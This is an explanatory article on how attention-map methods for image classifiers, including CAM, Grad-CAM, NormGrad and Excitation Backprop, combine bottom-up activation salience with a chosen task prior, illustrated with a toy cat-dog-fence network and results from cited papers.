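# Combining bottom-up salience and top-down task priors in attention maps for neural networks

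## What are bottom-up salience and a task prior?

An attention map is a heat map over an image that shows where a neural network responds most strongly, or where the evidence for its decision is concentrated. If a classifier labels a photograph "cat", for example, the map can show whether the evidence lies on the animal or on the sofa behind it. Engineers use these maps to debug models and to catch classifiers that rely on a shortcut in the background. Others use them to find objects in images that nobody has outlined. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on just one family of attention-map methods.

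An attention map can combine two kinds of information. Bottom-up salience is how important a location is, computed only from the network's intermediate units, and it stays the same whatever one wants to explain. A task prior is a choice, made before computing the map, of what the map should explain: the output "cat", the output "dog", some mixture of outputs, or the answer to a question. Methods multiply, add, subtract or divide the two, though a few keep them separate. How a method handles them considerably affects what a reader can conclude from the map.

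### Gaze, weights and explanations

The phrase "attention map" covers three different things, and *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) uses all of them. Gaze maps record where people's eyes rested, in this case while they judged the architectural style of buildings in Mexico. The self-attention weights of a vision transformer set how much each patch of an image draws on the other patches. Researchers compute explanation maps from a trained network to account for one of its outputs.

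A gaze map records where a person looked. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai, Khan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of machine attention, learned attention, which is a trainable part of the network, and post-hoc attention, which a researcher computes after training. Human gaze and these two kinds of attention may not agree. On the Mexican buildings, the explanation map closest to human gaze correlated with it at 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Salience and task are combined in the maps that researchers compute from a network, many of which don't involve self-attention weights.

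### Saliency maps and priority maps

Both components have older counterparts in research on human vision that predicts where the eyes will move next. *How is visual salience computed in the brain?* (Veale, Hafed and Yoshida, 2017) describes the standard model, which Koch and Ullman proposed and Itti and colleagues later implemented. Separate feature maps register brightness, colour, edge orientation and motion. Locations within each map compete, and the ones most unlike their surroundings win. The model then normalises the feature maps and merges them into one saliency map. This map doesn't record why a location stands out, so a yellow dot on a blue background and a still patch in a moving scene can have similar scores. Adding the viewer's goals turns the saliency map into a priority map.

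Goals change where people look. In *Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification*, Murabito, Spampinato and colleagues (2017) trained 12 people to recognise dog breeds and tracked their eyes as they tried to name the breed in each of 9,861 photographs. In free viewing, some fixations land on parts of a scene that don't help tell breeds apart. The fixations shifted when the viewers had to guess the breed.

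*Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), a glossary negotiated by 21 researchers with differing theoretical views, reserves "salience map" for maps that depend on the stimulus alone and uses "priority map" for those that also reflect task relevance or past experience. The researchers disagreed on whether "top-down" includes the after-effects of earlier searches, such as a pull towards a colour that used to bring a reward, or whether these are a separate source of guidance. How the brain merges salience with goals remains poorly understood, according to *The distinct role of human PIT in attention control* (PIT is the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a region at the side of the brain).

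Computer vision borrowed this scheme loosely. In the eye-movement model, salience is contrast, so a location scores only if it differs from its neighbours. The network measures called salience mostly add up responses without comparing a location with its surroundings. A priority map also predicts a future eye movement, whereas a map for the output "cat" explains a score the network has already computed.

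### From pixels to logits

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Researchers devised most of the early methods for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer applies the same set of feature detectors, called channels, at every position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an essay on ways to inspect such networks, treats a layer's output as a cube, with two sides for position in the image and the third for the channels. Each cell holds an activation, the number that one channel outputs at one position for that image. Channels in early layers respond to edges, and those in later layers respond to shapes and parts of objects, such as a dog's floppy ear.

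The grid usually shrinks in later layers. In two of the networks adapted in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), the last grid has only 14 by 14 places, with 1,024 channels at each. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each place corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, although its activation depends on a wider region.

The network then has to classify the image from this grid. Its last layer has one output unit for each class, 1,000 in the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used. Their networks pool each channel over all the places into a single total, and each output unit multiplies the totals by its own learned weights and adds up the products. The sum is the class's logit, its score before normalisation. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

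Pooling discards positions, so a high logit for "cat" means that the network found plenty of evidence for a cat, but it doesn't show where. A heat map restores the positions by assigning one number to each place on the grid. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it in. The map loses the channels, however, so nobody can tell from the colour at one spot whether an ear or a patch of fur produced it. Coarse grids also make the maps blurry, noticeably so at 7 by 7, the size of the last grid in several standard networks.

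### A cat, a dog and a fence

A very small network can illustrate both components. Its input picture has a cat, a dog and a fence in three separate places. Its last grid has three channels, which respond to cat features, dog features and texture, respectively. The output unit for "cat" has weights of 1, −1 and 0.5 on these channels, so dog features lower its score. The unit for "dog" has weights of −1, 1 and 0.5.

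| Place | Cat features | Dog features | Texture | Summed activations | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5 | −3 |
| Dog | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Fence | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All places | 4 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The channels sum to 4, 3 and 9 over the places. The logit for "cat" is therefore 4 − 3 + 4.5 = 5.5, and the logit for "dog" is −4 + 3 + 4.5 = 3.5. A softmax over these two classes gives about 88% for "cat" and 12% for "dog".

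The simplest bottom-up map sums the absolute activations over the channels at each location. *Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) defines it this way, on the stated assumption that the size of a unit's activation indicates how important the unit is for the given image. In the toy network, the sums are 6 for the cat, 5 for the dog and 5 for the fence. The calculation doesn't use the output weights, so the map is the same whether one asks about the cat or the dog.

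They depend on the chosen statistic, too. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also tried raising the activations to a power before summing, which favours places with a few very strong responses, and Lai and colleagues squared the activations. Squaring changes the toy map to 20, 13 and 25. The fence, which previously tied with the dog, now has the highest value because of a single channel.

Such maps work better on real photographs than this might suggest. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that they overlap with the objects the network predicts, and that the overlap tends to be greater in more accurate networks. In a face-recognition network, activations were high around the eyes, nose and lips in the middle layers, and across the whole face in the top layers. This is expected, because training on a task tuned the channels. Bottom-up salience in a network therefore doesn't depend on which output is chosen,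 but it always depends somewhat on the task the network was trained on, much as a person's earlier searches blur the line between stimulus-driven and goal-driven attention. Welleck, Cho and colleagues (2017) relied on this in *Saliency-based Sequential Image Attention with Multiset Prediction*. They first fine-tuned their network on the kinds of object they wanted it to attend to, so that its summed squared activations would be high around those objects.

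### Choosing what to explain

The term "prior" comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), whose *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* built on Selective Tuning, an earlier model of human attention. They specify the task as a probability distribution over the output units. Putting all the probability on one unit gives an explanation of that class, and spreading it over several gives a blend. The distribution sets which classes to explain and does not estimate what the picture contains. The toy network favours "cat" by 88 to 12, but we can still put the whole prior on "dog" to see what evidence there was for "dog".

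Changing the prior can reveal which cues a classifier uses. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on about 18,000 tags from web images and ran it on a photograph of a man, a woman and a child. The map for "couple" highlighted the two adults, but the map for "father" mostly highlighted the child, which suggests that the classifier had learned to recognise fathers by the presence of children. A map of summed activations could not have shown this, because it would have been identical for both tags.

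The task prior is easy to overlook in everyday use. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation method as a function that takes a model, an image and a class and returns a signed score for each place in the image. Unless stated otherwise, the paper uses the class that the model predicted. This default is sensible, but it means that the model's own prediction sets the prior, and a user who sees only that one map may think it shows everything that mattered. Eshghi and colleagues list targets other than a class, including an object detector's box and the similarity between an image and a text.

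### Class activation mapping

A class map is an attention map for one chosen output unit, and the best-known recipe for it is the class activation mapping (CAM) of Zhou and colleagues. It starts from the calculation that produces the logit and puts off the summing over places. For class c, the value of the map at position (x, y) is

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c · f_k(x, y)

where f_k(x, y) is the activation of channel k at that position and w_k^c is the weight from channel k to the output unit for c. At the cat's place in the toy picture, the map for "cat" is 1 × 4 − 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The same sum gives −2 at the dog and 2.5 at the fence. The map for "dog" is −3, 4 and 2.5. So the class maps do what the summed activations could not, and put each animal on top when it is the one in question.

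The values in a class map add up exactly to the logit, here 5 − 2 + 2.5 = 5.5. Zhou and colleagues obtain this equality by setting the bias, a constant that networks normally add to each logit, to zero. They found that this made little or no difference to accuracy. Many later methods replace negative values with zero, which breaks the equality. The map for "cat" then becomes 5, 0 and 2.5, which adds up to 7.5, and it no longer shows that the dog counted against "cat".

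On photographs, the maps differ by class as they should. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below. Zhou and colleagues also measured localisation, or how well the high values fall on the object that people have marked. Their best network was trained on labels for whole images, without boxes around objects. With five predicted boxes per image and some hand-tuned rules for drawing them, it failed on 37.1% of the test images, close to the 34.2% for AlexNet, a well-known network of the time that was trained on boxes. Better networks trained on boxes already failed much less often, with a rate of 26.7% for GoogLeNet.

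*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) points out that CAM works only on networks that pool each channel over the whole grid just before the output, so other networks must be rebuilt and retrained. When Zhou and colleagues did this, classification accuracy mostly fell by one or two percentage points. Grad-CAM, CAM's best-known successor, doesn't need this pooling because it computes the weights from gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an activation changed slightly.

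### The activations are already inside

A CAM combines bottom-up and top-down information, although people tend to class it as a top-down method. Each term in a CAM is a weight times an activation. Zhang and colleagues interpret the activation in such a product as the strength of a bottom-up feature, and the weight as the top-down expectation of that feature. The weights alone don't make a map, because those for "cat" are 1, −1 and 0.5 at every location. *DeepFeat* (2017), a model of visual saliency, uses a map of CNN features as its bottom-up part and a CAM as its top-down part. It adds the two, so it is adding activations to a map that already contains them.

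In the toy network, activations can change the class maps even when the weights stay the same. If the texture at the fence were twice as strong, 10 instead of 5, the map for "cat" would rise to 5 there, equal to its value at the cat. The map for "dog" would also reach 5 at the fence, above its value of 4 at the dog. A prior split evenly between the two animals does not favor them over the fence either. Averaging the original class maps gives 1 at the cat, 1 at the dog and 2.5 at the fence, because the animal features cancel and only the texture is left.

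*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* distinguishes between what a network detected, what would change its behaviour, and what caused its present behaviour. Activations show what the network detected, and gradients show what would change its behaviour. To estimate the cause, the essay multiplies a unit's activation by its gradient, which is the rate at which the output rises with that activation. In the toy network, the gradient is the output weight, so summing these estimates over the channels at each location gives the CAM.

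Few methods therefore leave out either component, and they differ mainly in how they compute and combine the two. Welleck and colleagues follow vision science most closely. They compute a saliency map S from squared activations, use a second network to generate a mask M, and multiply the two at each location to get what they call a priority map. Eshghi and colleagues find that most papers in the CAM family keep the weighted sum of activations and differ in how they obtain the weights, which layer they take the activations from, and how they test the result.

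## How do gradient-based maps mix the two?

Gradient-based maps use gradients where a CAM uses output weights. Backpropagation computes these gradients by starting at a chosen output and working backwards through the layers. The choice of output supplies the task prior, and the activations from the forward pass supply the bottom-up salience. The gradients and activations are then combined into one heat map.

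### Grad-CAM

The best-known recipe is the one that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). For a chosen class, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every activation in the last convolutional layer. It then averages each channel's gradients over all places, which gives one weight per channel:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_u g_k(u)

Here g_k(u) is the gradient for channel k at place u, and Z is the number of places. The map is the weighted sum of the activations x_k(u), with negative values set to zero:

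M(u) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · x_k(u))

In a network that pools its channels just before the output, the weights α_k are proportional to the output weights, so the map is the positive part of the CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues used the method to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, a standard CNN with several layers between its last grid and its output. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM's boxes failed on 56.5% of the images, against 57.2% for a CAM on a rebuilt VGG-16. With five guesses the CAM was slightly ahead, but the rebuilt network misclassified about three percentage points more images on its first guess. The chosen output can also be something other than a class, such as a word in a caption.

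Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because those locations probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects as well. Reversing the sign of the gradient recovers the discarded values, which can also be useful. For "cat" in the toy picture of a cat, a dog and a fence, the reversed map is 2 at the dog and zero elsewhere, which shows that the dog counts against "cat".

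Grad-CAM maps also helped to find a shortcut in a classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell doctors from nurses. The classifier was trained on 250 search-engine images of each and reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

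### Extract and aggregate

Grad-CAM is one of many ways to combine gradients with activations. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) puts several of them into a common framework. Each location in a layer has an activation vector x, with one entry per channel, and a gradient vector g of the same length. Each method reduces these two vectors to a single number.

The framework measures how much each location in an image would contribute to the change in a layer's weights if the network took one training step on that image. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every location, so the gradient for those weights is a sum with one term per location. The "extract" phase takes these terms before they are summed, and the "aggregate" phase turns each one into a number.

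The form of the term depends on the layer. If the layer adds a constant to each channel, the term is the gradient g itself. If it multiplies each channel by a constant, the term is g ⊙ x, the product of each gradient with its own activation in x. For a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at a single location, the term is a matrix containing the product of every gradient with every activation.

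Not every point in a network has a suitable layer, so Rebuffi and colleagues imagine one that leaves its input unchanged, for instance by adding zero or multiplying by one. They then consider how training would change that layer. They tested this approach on 50,000 ImageNet images by comparing maps from real convolutional layers with maps from imagined ones. The average correlations between the two ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 at nine layers in two networks.

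Their derivation uses the gradient of the training loss. The toy calculations below use the gradient of the logit, as Grad-CAM does, so a positive gradient means more activation would raise the logit. In the toy network, the gradient for "cat" at every place equals the output weights, (1, −1, 0.5).

| Map | Number at each place | Cat | Dog | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | largest absolute entry of g | 1 | 1 | 1 |
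| Gradient times activation | sum of g ⊙ x | 5 | −2 | 2.5 |
| NormGrad | length of g × length of x | 6.7 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Selective NormGrad | length of the positive part of g ⊙ x | 4.1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The plain gradient comes from the imagined layer that adds zero. Its map is flat because it leaves out the activations and the gradient is the same everywhere in this layer. In earlier layers and at the pixels, the gradient varies from place to place.

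Gradient times activation comes from the imagined layer that multiplies by one, and in the toy network it reproduces the CAM. Rebuffi and colleagues call it linear approximation because it estimates how far the score would fall if the activations at a location dropped to zero. The estimate is exact in the toy network, where setting the cat's activations to zero lowers the logit from 5.5 to 0.5.

NormGrad is Rebuffi and colleagues' own proposal. They wanted an aggregation that would also work for the matrix from a convolution, and chose its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For this matrix, the norm equals the length of g times the length of x. The gradient for "cat" has length √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5, and the activation vectors have lengths of about 4.5, 3.6 and 5, so the map is strongest at the fence. The gradient for "dog", (−1, 1, 0.5), also has length 1.5, so the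 two maps are identical.

The toy result holds for any network that pools its last grid, because the gradient is the same at every place in that layer. The gradient's length therefore multiplies the whole map by one constant, which disappears when software rescales the colours. This makes NormGrad at that layer a purely bottom-up map, which ranks places in the same order as the sum of squared activations that Lai and colleagues used. In other layers, the gradient's length can vary across the image, so the map can include some class information.

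Selective NormGrad removes the negative products before taking the norm. At the dog, the products for "cat" are 0, −3 and 1, so only the 1 is kept. The map for "dog" is 1 at the cat, 3.2 at the dog and 2.5 at the fence, so each animal again has the highest value in its own map. The filter makes the map specific to the class again because the sign of the gradient determines which channels can contribute. It also hides evidence against the class, since the dog now has a small positive value for "cat" where gradient times activation gives −2.

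### The sign carries the class

Rebuffi and colleagues measured class sensitivity on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. For each photograph, they made maps for the classes to which VGG-16 gave the highest and lowest probability, then computed the rank correlation between the two maps. A correlation of 1 means the choice of class didn't change the ranking of locations. They considered values near zero ideal, since a map for a class that isn't in the picture shouldn't highlight anything in particular.

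Guided backpropagation, a variant that lets only positive signals flow backwards, had correlations close to 1 at every layer, while Grad-CAM and gradient times activation had negative correlations. The toy network's ranking of the three places for "cat" is likewise reversed for "dog". Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the negative values to the network itself, which has learned to count evidence for one class against another. If so, a negative correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because the map depends strongly on the class.

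Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, tested the role of the sign directly. They changed Grad-CAM on VGG-16 only by adding an absolute value before the sum over channels. They then compared maps for the most and least likely classes on photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object, using a correlation based on the edges in each map. At the last layer, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.69. Earlier layers scored between 0.94 and 0.99 with the absolute value. In the toy network, the same change gives 5, 4 and 2.5 for both "cat" and "dog".

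Khakzar and colleagues also used the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the target object. On pictures with several kinds of object, Grad-CAM scored 74.1% when each object had its own map. When they used the top-scoring class's map for every object, the score fell to 48.9%, as it should if the maps differ by class. With the absolute value, the score fell only from 60.4% to 58.1%. Those maps still looked sensible, but they mostly outlined whatever stood out. Grad-CAM++, a popular variant that keeps only positive gradients, had a correlation of 0.37, so it lost some but not all of the class information.

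The most and least likely classes are easy to tell apart, however. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the two most likely classes and measured how much the top 5% of pixels in their maps overlapped. Using correctly classified ImageNet photographs, they tested whether the typical overlap was below half. Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 but not on ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt. Even on DenseNet-201, it failed when they took the map from the final normalisation layer instead of the last convolution. Some overlap is expected because a network's top two guesses are often similar breeds of the same animal. Still, a low correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes doesn't guarantee that Grad-CAM can explain why a network chose one plausible answer over another.

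### What averaging loses

Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, which keeps the sign of the average but discards the differences between places. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 at two places, with a gradient of 3 at the first and −1 at the second. Multiplying gradient by activation at each place gives 6 and −2. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and gives 2 at both places. It therefore marks the second place as evidence for the class, although it is evidence against it.

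Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, built their alternative on this point. HiResCAM multiplies each gradient by its own activation and sums over the channels, as gradient times activation does. They proved that if a single linear layer follows the last grid, these sums are exactly the terms the network adds, along with a constant, to get the score. Grad-CAM has the same guarantee only when the network pools the grid first, in which case both methods reduce to CAM. Neither method has this guarantee when several layers follow the grid.

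A more exact map isn't always better at finding objects. On PASCAL VOC, Draelos and Carin measured how well each map overlapped the object's true outline by dividing the shared area by the combined area. In a modified ResNet-34, Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger and rounder for most kinds of object. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object shouldn't be used to judge an explanation, because if a network recognises boats by the water, the map should highlight the water. In chest scans, Grad-CAM's bigger highlights could be misleading. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM gave the impression that the network had used the heart and the body wall.

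*CAMERAS* (2021) explains that averaging gradients makes the weights more stable, because individual gradients are very sensitive to small changes in the activations. However, averaging also loses fine detail.

### Class information fades towards the input

Maps from earlier layers have a finer grid than the coarse one at the last layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM distinguished classes less well there. Rebuffi and colleagues later looked for the cause in the activations. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and found that its accuracy generally rose with depth in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Early channels pick out edges that dogs and cats have in common, so they help less in telling the two apart.

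Grad-CAM breaks down because averaging the gradients gives every location the same channel weights, so only the activations can differ between locations. If the activations respond equally to the cat and the dog, no set of weights can separate the two. Gradients that keep their positions still can, because they can differ between the cat's location and the dog's. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% in the pointing game from its best layer, the last one. At most other layers, it scored below the 69.6% achieved by always pointing at the centre of the picture.

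Rebuffi and colleagues then combined maps from several layers. They weighted the layers equally, by depth, by how much their activations varied between images, or by the accuracy of the linear classifier, and either added or multiplied the weighted maps. The table gives pointing-game scores (%) on difficult PASCAL VOC images, where the object is small and appears with another kind of object.

| Map | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, best combination | VGG-16, best layer | VGG-16, best combination |
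|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 81.9 | 83.8 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Selective NormGrad | 77.0 | 79.1 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| NormGrad | 72.2 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Plain gradient | 70.3 | 69.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.3 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 67.8 |

Combining layers improved the two maps that multiply gradients and activations at each location and keep the sign. It barely helped NormGrad or the plain gradient, and it made Grad-CAM much worse on VGG-16. Each figure is the best of several options on the test images, so differences of a point or less mean little. The most reliable combination was a product weighted by classifier accuracy. A product is nonzero at a location only if every layer is nonzero there, so the late layers can keep the map on the class while the early layers sharpen the outline.

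In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast when they used maps to outline objects. Grad-CAM's overlap with the true outlines was 10.1% at the first of VGG-16's five stages, 14.0% at the fourth and 25.3% at the last. Adding all five maps gave 21.6%, worse than the last alone. Layer-CAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient if that gradient is positive, rose from 26.1% to 30.8% when they combined the five stages. Discarding negative and very small gradients raised the combined Grad-CAM map to 28.3%, also better than the last stage alone.

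In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer. They weighted each layer by its average channel weight for the class and capped unusually large weights at a level the user sets. On DenseNet-121, overlap with the object rose from 39.0% for ordinary Grad-CAM to 46.8%. The 46.8% is an upper bound, because they chose the best cap for each image by comparing the map with the object's true outline. They also used only pictures with a single kind of object, where a map that outlines anything conspicuous scores well whether or not it depends on the class. The result is therefore weak evidence that the early layers contributed class information.

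### An added training step

Rebuffi and colleagues also proposed a way to make any of these maps more sensitive to the class, which they call meta-saliency. Before computing the map, they let the network take one small training step towards the chosen class. If θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the training loss on the image with that class as its label, the new weights are

θ′ = θ − 2ε ∇ℓ(θ)

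where ε is a small number, 0.001 in their main test. They then compute the map with θ′ in place of θ.

The formula comes from asking which places would matter for the loss after a step of size ε. To a first approximation, that loss is ℓ(θ) − ε‖∇ℓ(θ)‖². Its gradient involves second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so Rebuffi and colleagues estimate them from the difference between two ordinary gradients. With the right spacing, most of the terms cancel, leaving the ordinary gradient at θ′. The whole procedure requires one extra forward and backward pass through the network.

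They expected the extra step to degrade the map for a class that isn't in the picture. One photograph showed a fence and what the network classified as a corgi; the network rated "black widow spider" the least likely class. Without the step, the selective NormGrad maps for "corgi" and "spider" were very similar, which is a reason not to rely too much on the toy network, where the same filter easily separated the cat from the dog. With the step, the spider map looked much more random. Across the 1,000 test photographs, the step moved the correlation between the two maps closer to zero for nearly all methods.

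Moving the correlations towards zero is a clear improvement for maps that were too similar. But gradient times activation had negative correlations, so the same shift also loses some of the evidence against the absent class. The map also no longer describes quite the same network, because the network's weights have changed slightly in favour of the answer the user asked about.

### How good is the linear estimate?

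Gradient times activation multiplies each activation by the slope at its current value, as if that slope stayed the same all the way down to zero. This is exact when only a linear layer follows, but activations farther from the output pass through many non-linear steps before reaching it.

Researchers now use the same estimate for more than heat maps. Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the difference between two activations to predict the effect of replacing one with the other. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares these predictions with actual replacements in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. For one of the models, π0.5, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.089, and for one type of change the prediction had the wrong sign. The study concludes that how reliable the estimate is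 depends on the model. For language models, *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) keeps the linear estimate but replaces the raw gradient with a modified one, because raw gradients in deep networks can be unstable.

The alternative is to alter the image and measure how the network's output changes. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that methods which search for the best regions to mask now score highest on tests of faithfulness, which measure how well a map predicts the effect of altering the image. The simplest such search adds one region at a time, trying every remaining region at each step. With 64 regions, that takes about 2,000 runs of the network, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

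## How does Excitation Backprop combine them?

Excitation Backprop, Zhang and colleagues' method, combines salience and task without gradients. The user divides a total probability of 1 among the output units, and the method passes it down through the layers. At each step, a unit's share goes to the lower units that helped activate it, in proportion to their contributions. The map shows how much of the total reaches each location.

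### One winner or many

The idea comes from Selective Tuning, a model of visual attention in humans and other primates that *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning* (Tsotsos, Culhane and colleagues, 1995) presented. *Attending to Motion* (Tsotsos, Pomplun and colleagues, 2002) describes how it works on a pyramid of layers. The image first activates the units from the bottom up, sometimes with a bias towards features that matter for the task. A winner-take-all competition then finds the strongest response in the top layer. Another competition picks the strongest of the units that feed this winner, and the model prunes the connections that don't contribute to the winner. Repeating this layer by layer traces the winner back to a location in the image. The image then passes through the network again, without interference from the selected object's surroundings.

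The demonstration used a film of a rotating checkerboard and a box approaching the camera. The model located the box first. It then suppressed the path it had just found, so it selected the checkerboard in the next cycle.

Selective Tuning produces a binary map because it either keeps or discards each connection. Keeping a single winner at each step can also lead to the wrong location. In the toy picture of a cat, a dog and a fence, texture contributes 4.5 to the logit for "cat", slightly more than the 4 from cat features. Texture is strongest at the fence, so a trace that always follows the largest contribution ends there, even though the cat's location adds 5 to the logit and the fence only 2.5.

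Zhang and colleagues replaced the strict competition with a random draw, in which stronger contributors win more often but weaker ones can still win. Their map shows each unit's probability of winning, so it can reflect small differences between two priors that a binary map would not show.

### The propagation rule

The method starts from the task prior, which Zhang and colleagues write as P(A₀), where A₀ is the first winner, an output unit drawn at random from the prior. Suppose that unit i has won. The next winner is one of the units in the layer below that feed into i, and unit j wins with probability

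P(j | i) = a_j · w_ji / Σ_k a_k · w_ki

Here a_j is the activation of unit j and w_ji is the weight of its connection to i. The sum runs over the lower units with positive weights. A unit with a negative weight can't win, because it could only have lowered the activation of i. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The rule multiplies a feature's activation, the bottom-up factor, by its weight, the top-down factor, so the feature gets a share only if it is both present and relevant.

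Multiplication also makes the map independent of the scale of each channel. If we doubled every texture activation in the toy network and halved the texture weights, the classifier's outputs would stay the same. The summed activations would change from 6, 5 and 5 to 8, 7 and 10, which would move the peak from the cat to the fence. The Excitation Backprop map would not change, because the products of activation and weight would be the same.

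A lower unit usually feeds several upper units and can win through any of them. Its overall chance, called the marginal winning probability, is therefore a sum over the upper units:

P(j) = Σ_i P(j | i) · P(i)

The calculation starts with the prior and works down one layer at a time. The user chooses the layer at which to stop, and the heat map is the sum of the probabilities across all channels at each location in that layer.

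### One layer in five steps

Zhang and colleagues process a whole layer at once, using operations that deep-learning software already provides. For the output layer of the toy network, with the whole prior on "cat", the steps are:

1. Set the negative weights to zero. The weights for "cat" become 1, 0 and 0.5.
2. Run the layer forwards with these weights. The pooled activations of 4, 3 and 9 give 4 + 0 + 4.5 = 8.5.
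3. Divide the probability of each upper unit by its result from step 2. For "cat", this is 1 / 8.5, or about 0.118.
4. Run the layer backwards with the positive weights, which gives 0.118, 0 and 0.059 for the three channels.
5. Multiply by the activations of the lower units. The cat-feature channel gets 0.47, the dog-feature channel 0 and the texture channel 0.53.

The next layer down is the pooling layer, where every weight is 1. All the cat features are at the cat, so that location receives the full 0.47. The texture channel has activations of 2, 2 and 5, so its 0.53 splits into 0.12, 0.12 and 0.29. The totals are 0.59 for the cat, 0.12 for the dog and 0.29 for the fence. The texture channel received more probability than the cat features did, but most of it went to the fence and the rest was split between the cat and the dog, so the cat still has the highest total.

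| Prior | Cat | Dog | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on "cat" | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| All on "dog" | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Half on each | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

In a network that pools its last grid, Excitation Backprop produces a CAM without its negative weights, divided by the sum of its values. For "cat", the values before division are 5, 1 and 2.5. The true CAM has −2 at the dog, but Excitation Backprop drops this evidence against "cat" and gives the dog a small positive share because of its texture.

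Normalisation also removes the strength of the evidence. The logits for "cat" and "dog" are 5.5 and 3.5, but both maps add up to 1. Each map shows how the supporting evidence is distributed, but not whether the network assigned the class a high probability.

Dropping the negative weights and normalising each class both help when the prior covers several classes. Averaging the CAMs for "cat" and "dog" gave the fence the highest value. Without the negative weights, the average is 3 at the cat and 2.5 at both the dog and the fence. Normalising each class before averaging gives "dog" the same influence as "cat" despite its smaller total, which raises the dog slightly above the fence.

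Steps 2 and 4 take most of the time. They make the method need about twice as much computation per layer as ordinary backpropagation, although it can stop at an intermediate layer. Some layers need no calculation. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, has one input for each output, so the probability passes straight through, and units with zero activation never win. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several values, so the probability goes to the position that value came from.

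Newer networks have layers that the original rule doesn't cover. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.excitation_backprop* passes probability unchanged through batch normalisation, which rescales activations during the forward pass. ResNets add the output of some layers to an earlier activation, and there the code divides the probability in proportion to the two values. One of them can be negative because it hasn't been through a ReLU yet. If the values are −1 and 3, the shares are −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 1 but aren't probabilities.

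### A random walk through the network

Zhang and colleagues also describe the method as an absorbing Markov chain, a random walk that eventually reaches a state it can't leave. The walk starts at an output unit drawn from the prior. From each unit i, it moves to a unit j below with probability P(j | i), and it stops at the bottom layer.

Let Q be the matrix of probabilities for moving between the units where the walk can continue. Then Q² gives the probabilities for two steps, Q³ for three, and so on. Adding them all up gives

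N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the starting point. Each entry of N is the expected number of visits to one unit by a walker who starts at another. Signals in a feedforward network never loop back, so the walker visits a unit at most once. The expected number of visits is therefore the same as the probability of a visit, which is the marginal winning probability. Nobody has to build N in practice, because the layer-by-layer calculation gives the same answer.

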